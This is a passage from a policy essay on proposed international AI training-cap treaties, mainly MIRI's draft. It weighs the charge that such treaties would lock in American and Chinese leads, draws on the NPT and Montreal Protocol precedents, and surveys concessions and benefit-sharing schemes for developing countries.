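Under the first version, the ten elected countries could grant an exception without the support of any permanent member, and any six council members could block one. Under the second, a Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need an American and a Chinese signature. An American company would need a Chinese signature too, so the United States and China would check each other, but nobody else would check them. The two powers would also receive all the information that the treaty's staff collected.

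The later amendment rule is harsher than the one in the final NPT, under which an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the draft treaty, Washington and Beijing could change every member's obligations as soon as they agreed. Other members could suggest changes, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a small council can change the rules quickly, which matters if the technology is dangerous and moves fast. They expect the council to grow to include states with significant power or leverage over AI, which might include India but almost certainly not Zambia.

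The paper also outlines how such an agreement could come about, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would then lead negotiations on the limits, and other countries would join over time. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles an early step on this path, though neither has said that it will lead to further steps.

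### Staying out, or leaving

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Even sales of ordinary advanced chips, including the processors in most phones and laptops, would need authorisation. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member country or use foreign models online, but Scher and colleagues note that members could end this access too.

Both versions presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Under the harshest provision, a member with credible evidence of this could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even if the target were a country that had never signed. The member would normally try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

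As safeguards, the draft treaty requires an attacker to explain itself publicly and to stop once the threat has gone, and forbids it to annex territory. The council reviews each attack. In the later version, though, the council initially consists of only the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself. The treaty would also let a member strike an American data centre, but any government that did so would risk war with a nuclear power.

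India lost most of its nuclear trade as punishment for testing a bomb outside the NPT. A country that stayed outside MIRI's draft treaty and developed the AI it bans would risk being bombed. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and many developing countries have long opposed stretching it to cover pre-emption. MIRI argues that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so no country can safely opt out. If so, a clause allowing such attacks is hard to avoid, but a government that doubts the premise would see it as a licence for strong states to attack weak ones.

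Leaving the treaty would be nearly as hard as staying out of it. A member would have to give a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and hand over or disable all its registered clusters and its chip-making equipment. It would also have to show that it could no longer run models above the treaty's limits, while the remaining members kept running theirs.

### What a country without frontier AI would get

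The main reward for joining is permission to own and use AI chips, which Scher and colleagues describe as a positive incentive. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval. But permission is worth little to a government that can't afford the chips. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. Countries that already own most of the chips would need most of the replacements, so the limit could preserve the current distribution of computing power as well as of models.

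Neither draft includes a fund. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets members make voluntary contributions to capacity-building, including beneficial uses of safe AI. The later version omits that clause, though its staging plan mentions pooled resources. By contrast, the NPT obliges states with nuclear technology to cooperate in developing its peaceful uses in other countries. The G77 has repeatedly asked for finance and technology transfer, but neither draft's articles provide them.

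A similar plan, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would give members technical support in managing their AI systems. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would negotiate first, and export controls would then encourage everyone else to join.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the leading countries have trained a model with 10^27 operations, a newcomer's largest run used 10^23, and a treaty then caps training at 10^24. The leaders start with a 10,000-fold advantage in training operations. The table shows three versions of the treaty and assumes that the newcomer trains up to the cap.

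| Rule | Leaders' largest model | Newcomer's largest model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders keep their existing models | 10^27 | 10^24 | 1,000-fold, for as long as the cap lasts |
| Everyone withdraws models above the cap | 10^24 | 10^24 | None |
| The drafters may license their own runs above the cap | 10^28, then more | 10^24 | 10,000-fold, then more |

In the first case, the newcomer narrows the gap from 10,000-fold to 1,000-fold but can never narrow it further. In the second, the cap is the same for all. In the third, one further tenfold increase by the leaders restores the original gap, and another widens it to 100,000-fold.

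But compute is only a rough measure of capability. A model trained with 1,000 times the compute is not 1,000 times as useful, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones with far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

The example also leaves out open-weight models. A newcomer could download any published before the treaty and adapt it within the 10^23 limit. The newcomer's disadvantage would then be the gap between the best open model and the best closed one on the day the treaty took effect.

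Better training methods could close the gap even under a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a newcomer confined to 10^24 operations would match the leaders' old 10^27 model after a little over six years, since closing a thousandfold gap takes about 6.3 threefold reductions. The cap alone would therefore only delay the newcomer, while the ban on research would make the lead last.

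MIRI has a serious reason for the research ban, since progress would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. But a government worried about lock-in has more to fear from this ban than from the cap, which attracts more attention.

### Freezing a lead, or stopping everyone

A rule freezes a lead if it lets the leaders keep something that others may not acquire. MIRI's draft treaty (the first row of the table) would bind leaders and latecomers equally by stopping everyone from training larger models, but it would freeze the lead in models that already exist.

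MIRI's limits are fairer than the NPT's, which let the nuclear powers go on building warheads. They are close to what India's delegate V. C. Trivedi proposed in 1967, a halt to production that would have let the superpowers keep their existing weapons. An Indian government that rejected them on principle would have to explain why a freeze is no longer acceptable. It could fairly answer that Trivedi did not propose to let the United States and the Soviet Union amend the treaty by themselves.

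The leaders would also give up a great deal. American companies would keep their closed models and most of the world's chips, but they could no longer use the chips to move further ahead. Scher and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Still, these companies would lose far more money than any firm in a country that had never planned a large training run.

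MIRI could have gone further and required the withdrawal of existing models above the cap, as in the second row. That would be impossible for open-weight models but feasible for closed ones. There is a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite to show that a limit can be lower than what states already have. Under that treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The naval treaty was not entirely fair either, since it allowed Japan only three-fifths of the American or British tonnage in capital ships.

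The third row is a risk for latecomers mainly in the later version. Neither draft gives the states that write the treaty a right to train above the cap, and the exceptions are for purposes such as safety testing, medicine and self-driving cars. But if only Washington and Beijing sat on the council, the later text would allow them to approve exceptions that suited only themselves, or to amend the cap. Under the earlier If Anyone Builds It draft, they would need ten votes out of 15 for an exception, and any member could block an amendment.

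The draft's permission to keep using existing models might not last either. Scher and colleagues allowed it because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. They write that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well. By June 2026 the American government thought two Anthropic models too dangerous for foreigners to use, so a treaty that began now might have to restrict the strongest existing models. That would shrink the leaders' advantage if the restriction applied to everyone, and increase it if the American and Chinese governments exempted themselves.

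### Do poorer countries gain from restraint?

Supporters of a cap can reply that countries without frontier AI have the most to fear from it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) describes six ways that future systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable work could harm these countries more than others. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, whose researchers work on AI safety.

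Their first concern is economic, because many developing countries have grown by selling cheap labour, including call-centre and IT work that foreign companies could automate and bring home. Highly capable AI could also worsen wars in the regions that already have the most, as outside powers supply new weapons to the warring sides, much as they have supplied drones in Sudan. Governments in countries with weak courts and few data-protection laws could use such AI to watch and silence opponents.

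Abungu and colleagues also warn of manipulation, because surveys find greater trust in AI in countries such as India and Brazil than in richer ones. The remaining two harms are the further subordination of local cultures to Western ones, and mass death if developers lose control of their systems. They consider such deaths especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor received most of its benefits.

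They argue that domestic law would offer limited protection, because users could get round a block on foreign models and the data centres might be abroad. This step matters most to supporters of a treaty, because a country that can't protect itself at home needs limits on the countries where companies build the models.

Abungu and colleagues want governments to appoint expert groups, include the risks in their policies and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western countries. They don't ask for a training cap or discuss MIRI's treaty, which came out later. The claim that poorer countries would gain from a cap is an inference from their argument.

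A halt at 10^24 operations would reduce the danger of losing control of a far more capable system, and might slow the automation of exported services. It would do less to limit surveillance, which governments carry out with existing tools. MIRI's scheme requires states to monitor AI researchers' work. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse such provisions, though they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

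The cap might make matters worse for culture. Abungu and colleagues doubt that adapting a Western model to local data changes its basic values much. If they are right, a country that wanted a model that reflected its own values would have to train one from scratch. The cap would limit that training to 10^24 operations, while people elsewhere went on using larger Western models.

The paper's argument also supports restraint more than it supports a condominium. The paper argues that developing countries should influence how companies and governments build advanced AI. Joining a treaty run by Washington and Beijing might make those countries safer, but would give them hardly any influence. A government persuaded by the paper could, without contradiction, support MIRI's limits and reject its two-member council.

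### Does the nuclear precedent fit?

MIRI models the preamble of its draft treaty on the NPT's and takes many of the other provisions from arms control. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this approach is mistaken in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear fission matters in world politics mainly as a weapon. No ingredient of AI is as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese firms may learn to make their own. Anyone can copy software. Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

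The first and third points have opposite implications for lock-in. A cap on a general-purpose technology could slow a poor country's growth in farming, health care and industry, whereas most countries lost very little by giving up the bomb. But less capable AI is still valuable, so a country held at 10^24 operations would have useful models, while a country without the bomb has no weaker version of it.

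Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change the third point by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. MIRI's whole case depends on that idea. People who disagree about the nuclear comparison are therefore often disagreeing about whether superintelligence is coming, which historical evidence cannot settle.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier training in large data centres plausibly meets the last two conditions today. It would stop meeting them if better methods made the same models cheap to train, which is another reason MIRI wants to restrict research.

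The comparison can also be useful where it fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI, and finds that many use it to learn what to avoid or to widen the range of ideas people take seriously. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and co-authors, whose work Hatz discusses, conclude that rivals will never see a plan that locks in one country's lead as fair.

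That lesson helps explain why a US–China treaty would have to satisfy Beijing, but it applies less to poorer countries, which could not have stopped the NPT by staying out. *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper given at a British conference, argues that this has changed. It holds that the NPT worked partly because the great powers silenced much of the Global South, that AI governance cannot rely on silencing it when chips depend on African minerals, and that the unkept promise of disarmament has used up the trust another such bargain would need.

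"Silenced" is too strong a word for the 1960s, since some African governments took part in the Geneva talks and others abstained in the final vote. The minerals do matter, but they give bargaining power only to the countries that have them, and only if those countries act together or the buyers have no other supplier. Kazakhstan has used its minerals to keep a place in both the American and the Chinese coalitions. Most of the countries that a cap would hold back have no comparable resource to withhold.

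## How India and China were brought into the Montreal Protocol

In the late 1980s, rich countries wanted India and China to join the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Neither country used much of these chemicals yet, but both expected to use far more, perhaps enough to cancel the cuts that rich countries were making. This gave them bargaining power, and they stayed out until the treaty's members agreed to pay for the switch to other chemicals.

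The ozone layer protects people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It is destroyed by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and by halons, used in fire extinguishers. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to freeze their production of CFCs and then halve it. The hardest bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, whose companies made most of the world's CFCs. When the treaty entered into force in January 1989, neither India nor China had joined.

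### The objection

Rich countries had released most of the CFCs already in the air and had built their refrigeration industries on them. Joining the protocol would have meant India and China giving up the same cheap chemicals just as more of their people were starting to buy refrigerators. A few Western chemical companies held the patents on the likely replacements, so the countries that had caused the damage might also profit from the switch.

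The 1987 treaty let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year delay its cuts for ten years, provided it stayed below that level. But members promised only to make money and technology easier to obtain, and the grace period alone did not persuade India or China to join.

The treaty's members met in London in June 1990 to strengthen it. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records several complaints from developing countries. One delegate said the limits held them 70% below the level of rich countries, and that quotas on CFCs were driving investors away. Another pointed out that rich governments wrote laws to stop exports of harmful technology, yet said they could not guarantee transfers of safe technology. Developing countries could make a similar complaint about American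 policy on AI chips and technology transfer.

### Why the members could not ignore it

Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP, told the London meeting that the treaty's 60 members accounted for over 90% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals. But India and China, which together had more than a third of the world's people, had still not joined.

India and China had about 2 billion people in 1990. If each person had used 0.3 kg of CFCs a year, the two countries would have used 600,000 tonnes, over half of the roughly 1.1 million tonnes the world used in 1986. As members they could have used that much during the grace period, and as non-members they would have had no limit. Both still used far less than that. Even in 1997, India made less than 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, or about 0.02 kg per person, according to *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental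 agreement*, by the Indian group Development Alternatives.

India and China could therefore demand payment for joining the treaty, since it would fail without them. One can call this power holdout leverage. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, more or less conceded this in London when she said the controls could succeed only if every country signed. She offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. In 1967, American officials had made the opposite judgment about India and the NPT.

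The members could also punish countries that stayed out, which gave India and China some reason to settle too. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. They also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs. India made its own CFCs and could have kept supplying its home market, but an Indian company that wanted to export refrigerators would have lost many customers.

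### The London settlement

India and China were among the 42 non-members that attended the London meeting, alongside 54 members. Their delegations had already drafted terms on which developing countries would act, covering money, a grace period and access to technology. The two countries therefore helped shape the amendments before accepting any obligation.

Under the new timetable, rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1995 and end it by 2000. Developing countries below the threshold would follow ten years later. Every country would eventually have to stop, and those that had used the most would stop first. The NPT sets no deadline for the five nuclear powers to give up their weapons.

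The London amendments also created the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries would contribute to it according to their share of the UN budget, with no country paying more than a quarter. The fund would cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. For a refrigerator factory, this might include new equipment, patent royalties and retraining, but not the cost of building the factory. The money had to come on top of existing aid.

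The fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined. Negotiators had India and China in mind, though the text did not name them. China announced at a meeting in June 1991 that it would accede. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the same meeting raised the fund to $200 million, using half of the extra $80 million.

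The clause on technology was weaker. Each member agreed to take "every practicable step" to get the best substitutes to developing countries quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". No government promised to make companies hand over patents. Some delegates had wanted a stronger clause, and one thought the technology should be free.

But the amended treaty made up for much of this by linking the two sides' duties. It recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A country that could not meet its targets because this support had not arrived could notify the other members, who then could not begin proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the problem. Under the NPT, by contrast, a non-nuclear state's duties do not formally depend on whether the nuclear powers disarm or share civil technology.

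Developing countries also gained an equal say over the money. The fund's executive committee has 14 members, seven from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so neither group can impose a decision on the other. India sat on the committee in 2024 and China in 2025 (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

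Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates exceeded the threshold for use per head, so they had to contribute to the fund instead of drawing on it. Another developing country, still outside the treaty, complained that it fell awkwardly between the rules for rich and poor countries.

After the members adopted the amendments, India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, but that the new text met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government, and China's delegate promised to do the same.

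### Accession and the money since

In August 1990 the Indian government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that joining the protocol would cost the government itself nothing, because the new fund was meant to pay for the switch to safe technology. China acceded in June 1991. India accepted both the original treaty and the London amendments on 19 June 1992. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, argues that such payments changed how the two countries weighed costs and benefits.

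By the end of 2025 the fund had approved $344.9 million for India, according to UNEP. China has received larger grants. In 2011 it obtained $265 million to reduce its use of HCFCs, according to IIR's *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*. HCFCs are weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that many factories had adopted in place of CFCs. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reports a further grant of up to $385 million to close the plants that made HCFCs.

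India often received much less than it asked for. It requested $250 million to end its CFC production, and the World Bank put the cost at $179 million. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reports that India got $82 million after four years of argument. Development Alternatives wrote in 1997 that India's whole programme would cost about $1.6 billion, and that the fund had approved some $24 million in four years. Donors were also slow to pay at first. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a speaker's complaint at the 1992 meeting that a great many countries had not sent their contributions.

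Even so, developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and halons, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has assisted 144 countries and had disbursed $3.9 billion by 2025, little more than $100 million a year. Either the Indian estimate was too high or Indian companies and consumers paid much of the cost themselves, and probably both are partly true.

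Donors have recently reduced their contributions. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, including about $526 million in new contributions. In November 2026 the members met in Kigali and agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fund could carry over $335 million that it had not spent, so the cut does not prove that donors have lost interest. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Much of the fund's work now concerns HFCs, which warm the climate but do little harm to the ozone layer.

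### Which of the conditions hold for AI

The donors did not want the fund to become a precedent for other negotiations, and one large contributor said so in London. The amended preamble justifies the exception on the grounds that the sum was predictable and could make a substantial difference to a scientifically established problem. The danger from frontier AI is more disputed, and AI only partly meets the other conditions that made the settlement possible.

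Rich countries gained from each country that joined the Protocol, because a tonne of CFCs released in India did as much damage to the ozone layer as a tonne released in Ohio. Scientists had already measured thinner ozone over Canada and central Europe. If the supporters of a training cap are right, a dangerous model built anywhere would also threaten everyone, and the United States and China would gain from every country that agreed not to build one. But only countries able to build such a model would have this leverage. Any country with a modest chemical industry could make CFCs, whereas training a frontier model takes chips that very few companies can produce. Washington and Beijing might find it cheaper to refuse chips to a holdout than to pay it to join.

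A stricter cap would give more countries this leverage, because more of them could obtain enough chips to reach it. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the cap in about 12 days, going by MIRI's own rates. At 2025 prices those chips would cost some $30 million, which dozens of governments could afford. Reaching a cap of 10^27 would take 100,000 of the same chips about four months, and only a few countries outside the United States and China could attempt that soon.

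India would be among them under either cap if it meets its target of 100,000 publicly backed chips, but it would have to bargain without China, which would be helping to make the offer. In the ozone talks, the two countries negotiated together until 2016, when they split over the timetable for cutting HFCs.

The members of the Montreal Protocol could also accept a delay for poor countries because CFCs do their harm gradually. Ten more years of modest use by those countries slowed the recovery of the ozone layer but did not prevent it. If a single AI training run could cause a catastrophe, no country could safely be given a ten-year grace period. If the danger instead builds up slowly, through misuse or lost jobs, a delay for countries that use little compute would be easier to defend.

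The costs of complying with an AI treaty would be harder to count than those of the Montreal Protocol. An engineer can estimate the price of converting a refrigerator factory, and a committee can dispute the estimate. Some costs of an AI treaty could be estimated in the same way, such as those of registering chips, moving them to a monitored data centre or training inspectors. But nobody can estimate the value of a model that a country might have trained in 2035, or of the industry that might have grown from it. The $3 billion AI fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed avoids this problem because it would pay for general capacity rather than compliance with a limit.

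Substitutes for CFCs were on or near the market, and refrigerators that used them still kept food cold. The substitutes were imperfect, since HCFCs and then HFCs also had to be phased down, but no country had to do without refrigeration. For many purposes, a smaller AI model or access to someone else's large one might serve a poor country nearly as well as a frontier model of its own. But access can be withdrawn, as Anthropic's Indian customers learned in June 2026, whereas a factory converted to CFC substitutes keeps running whatever the donors later decide. Open-weight models would be the closest equivalent to the CFC substitutes of 1990, if a treaty still let companies publish them.

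## Concessions that could answer the charge of lock-in

India and China joined the Montreal Protocol in return for money, extra time and an equal vote over the treaty's fund. Concessions in an AI treaty would have to address more, because the charge of lock-in combines two complaints. Latecomers fear that the rules would keep them behind permanently, and they object that two governments would write the rules without them. A concession that addresses one complaint may not address the other.

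Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies as powerful as advanced AI, including people who did nothing to create them. They treat the right to a say in governing the technology as a separate claim and leave open how governments would deliver the benefits.

The table sets out seven concessions that developing countries could ask for.

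| Concession | Objection it answers | Main cost to Washington and Beijing | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting rounds in which others can amend the text | Two governments wrote the rules | Their own compromises may come apart | Law of the Sea: others won a great deal, and the United States stayed out |
| Limits that bind the drafters equally | The leaders keep what others may not have | Lost income and a smaller lead | Biological weapons: one of the two drafters cheated |
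| Dated duties and an expiry clause | The inequality never ends | A new bargain at every renewal | Chemical weapons: kept, but years late |
| Guaranteed access below the limit | Latecomers lack models and compute | Chips and subsidies | Nuclear fuel bank: stocked, apparently never used |
| No cut-offs for members that comply | Access depends on the exporter's mood | A tool of foreign policy | Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors: broken |
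| A fund with equal votes | Limits come without help | Money, and control over spending it | Ozone fund: paid, though less than recipients wanted |
| Inspectors and a board from every region | Outsiders have no vote | Their joint veto, and some secrecy | Chemical weapons: mostly kept |

### Writing and ending the rules

Opening the draft to amendment would take Washington and Beijing more time, and other governments might undo compromises that the two had struggled to reach. Washington and Beijing could break a promise to open the draft without seeming to, by settling the main terms beforehand and accepting only changes that mattered little to them. Washington and Moscow did much of this with the NPT, although they gave way on its duration and its amendment rules.

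Outsiders can also win concessions so large that a major power refuses to join. In the talks on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, from 1973 to 1982, developing countries obtained an international authority over deep-seabed mining and a duty on mining companies to sell it their technology. The United States refused to sign. In 1994 governments dropped the duty and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined, but it still has not joined. An AI treaty without the United States would be nearly pointless, so developing countries would have to limit their amendments to what it would accept.

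Equal limits on training would answer the complaint about lost ground most directly. They would constrain the United States more than China, because it has more chips that it could no longer use for larger training runs. Washington and Beijing could weaken the rule by exempting their armed forces. The UN resolutions of 2024 and China's new AI organisation all exclude military AI, and a training cap that did the same would let both armed forces train models of any size.

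The drafters could also cheat. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a Biological Weapons Convention to the Geneva disarmament committee, much as they had with the NPT, but this time the ban covered every party. The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to find and which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. If one drafter of an AI treaty cheated, the other might discover it through its spies, but Ghana or Peru almost certainly would not.

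Deadlines make it easier to see when a promise has been broken. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required members to destroy their stocks by April 2007, with a possible extension of five years. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, so both missed even the extended deadline, but they did finish. The NPT's promise of disarmament has no deadline, which makes it harder to show that the nuclear powers have broken it. Deadlines don't deserve all the credit for the destruction of chemical weapons, since both countries had their own reasons to get rid of ageing shells.

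An expiry clause would give outsiders a new chance to bargain. Non-nuclear states had one such chance in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in return for political promises that the nuclear powers mostly failed to keep. If an AI treaty lapsed every ten years unless a majority in each region renewed it, outsiders could withhold their votes until the leaders had kept their promises. Supporters of the treaty would object that the danger does not end on a fixed date, and that a lapse would free everyone to race at once. A milder clause would raise the cap automatically every few years unless the governing board voted to hold it down, so the leaders would have to keep making the case for restraint.

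### A board and inspectors from every region

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, shows that great powers will sometimes accept such a board. Its executive council has 41 members, including nine from Africa, nine from Asia and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean. Some of each region's seats go to the countries with the largest chemical industries, a rule that an AI treaty could adapt to data centres. No country has a veto, and OPCW inspectors spent years inside the plants where the United States and Russia destroyed their chemical weapons.

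A powerful member can still pressure such a body into doing what it wants. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat whom the members had re-elected two years earlier. It threatened to withhold its contribution, and the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not get the job back. An AI agency that relied on Washington and Beijing for most of its budget would be just as vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

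The largest concession for Washington and Beijing would be giving up the joint veto that MIRI's revised draft treaty would give them. With a regional board, either could be outvoted on an inspection of its own laboratories.

The United States and China might need outsiders to inspect each other's AI systems. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities and promises, partly because nobody can see fully inside the systems. Influence therefore passes to whoever runs the audits and issues the certificates. Tran expects "technological swing states", which have technical skill and close ties to both powers, to take up this work, and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. A Singaporean inspector might be welcome both in Virginia, where a Chinese inspector would not be, and in Guizhou, where an American would not be.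 This gives swing states bargaining power, but few countries qualify, and Tran's argument gives Washington and Beijing no reason to want inspectors from a country such as Malawi.

### Published schemes for sharing the benefits

The other concessions all concern what members would receive. The fullest survey of the options, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), distinguishes three things that leading countries could share. The first is the means of making AI, such as computing time, data and training for engineers. The second is access to finished models, through lower prices or published weights. The third is the money that AI earns.

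Money is the most flexible concession, since a government could spend it on electricity or clinics instead of AI. One way to raise it is the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Another is a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends abroad. Companies have little reason to give up profits voluntarily. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

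*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a treaty in which benefit-sharing is part of the bargain and members make three commitments. O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, takes the name from "Atoms for Peace", Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to spread civil nuclear technology.

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard aimed at catastrophes.
- The countries that gained most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
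- All of them would keep advanced chips and dangerous models from countries that stayed out.

Sharing the benefits of AI compensates countries for accepting regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those that accepted. Countries that break the rules risk expulsion, which would cut them off from frontier chips and models. O'Keefe thinks the threat is credible because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

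O'Keefe concedes that many people in the Global South think the IAEA's similar programmes fell short of their promises. He therefore wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and well represented from the start in shaping the whole agreement. He also suggests formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members from acting unilaterally. The case for such procedures looks stronger since Washington cut off two American models in June 2026 without consulting anyone.

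*Chips for Peace* proposes an arrangement with the United States and its allies at its core, not a US–China condominium. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, and he presents the plan partly as an attractive alternative to China's development programmes.

Other proposals differ mainly in how they would attract members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would offer benefits, pooling members' money to build or buy AI systems for people the market serves badly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a certification scheme that would penalise countries that stayed out by requiring countries to restrict trade in AI products with any country that lacked a certificate.

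*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two separate reasons for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is that everyone bears some of the risk and so deserves some of the benefit. The second is that treaties are deals, as with the Nagoya Protocol, which can be crudely described as payment for genetic resources. If an AI treaty is such a deal, most developing countries can offer only their own restraint, and what they get in return depends on how much anyone fears what they might otherwise build.

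### Access can spread what the treaty restrains

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with two inventions. In the seventeenth century the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died for lack of them. In 1959 a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, designed the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let every other carmaker copy it royalty-free. Sharing was clearly right for both inventions, not least because they are hard to misuse.

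Frontier models are a harder case. If some AI is too dangerous to spread, as the treaty would presume, a promise to spread AI could defeat the treaty's purpose. O'Keefe worries that a country could join, collect its chips and model weights, and then leave with them. The worry has some basis, since India used a Canadian reactor for its 1974 nuclear test. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing can attract more competitors to the frontier, who may then skimp on safety testing to catch up.

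Giving only what the giver can take back would solve this problem, but it would create another for the recipient.

| What a member receives | Can the giver take it back? | Could it help someone break the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Online use of a leading model | Yes, at once | Not by itself, though users might misuse the model |
| Time on a foreign cloud | Yes, at once | Yes, but the provider can watch for it |
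| Chips in the country | No | Yes, unless inspectors monitor them |
| Weights of a model below the limit | No | Very little |
| Money | Not once spent | Only if it buys chips |

The online services that the United States and China can most safely offer are the least secure for countries such as Kenya or India, because the supplier can withdraw them. A country that built its hospitals and tax office around such a service would gain real benefits but would also be easier to coerce. Dennis and colleagues describe this danger and suggest technical ways to narrow the gap between the supplier's security and the recipient's, such as chips with built-in mechanisms that report or limit how owners use them. These mechanisms need much more research, and a recipient might reasonably see them as a foreign inspector in its own data centre.

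The fourth row is the most promising. If a treaty lets anyone train a model below the limit, publishing that model's weights releases nothing that the treaty restricts. Washington and Beijing could therefore promise never to restrict open-weight models below the limit, with almost no loss of safety by their own standard. That promise would not cover the stronger models that the leaders trained before the treaty and were allowed to keep. For those, supervised online use may be the most that anyone would offer.

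Dennis and colleagues also warn that a leading state could impose new controls on technology that would have reached other countries through ordinary trade, then offer to relax them in return for signing. MIRI's draft treaty comes close to this when it presents permission to own AI chips as a reward for joining. A fair way to value a concession is therefore to compare it with what a country would have had without a treaty. By that measure, a promise of chips is worth a good deal if they are cheap or free, but nothing if the country could already buy them on the same terms.

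### Guaranteed access, and no cut-offs

A guarantee of access can fail if the price is too high. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT would take at least 20% of the average income in a low-income country. In January 2025 no leading developer charged less in poorer countries, though OpenAI has since sold a cheaper plan in India. The guarantee would have to include an affordable price, and Washington and Beijing would have to subsidise it or make their companies do so.

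The IAEA's uranium bank is a working model for guaranteed supply. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Members can buy from it if their normal supply has failed and their nuclear sites are open to inspectors. Donors gave $150 million to set it up. Apparently no country has needed it yet, so it is untested, but no single exporter controls the uranium.

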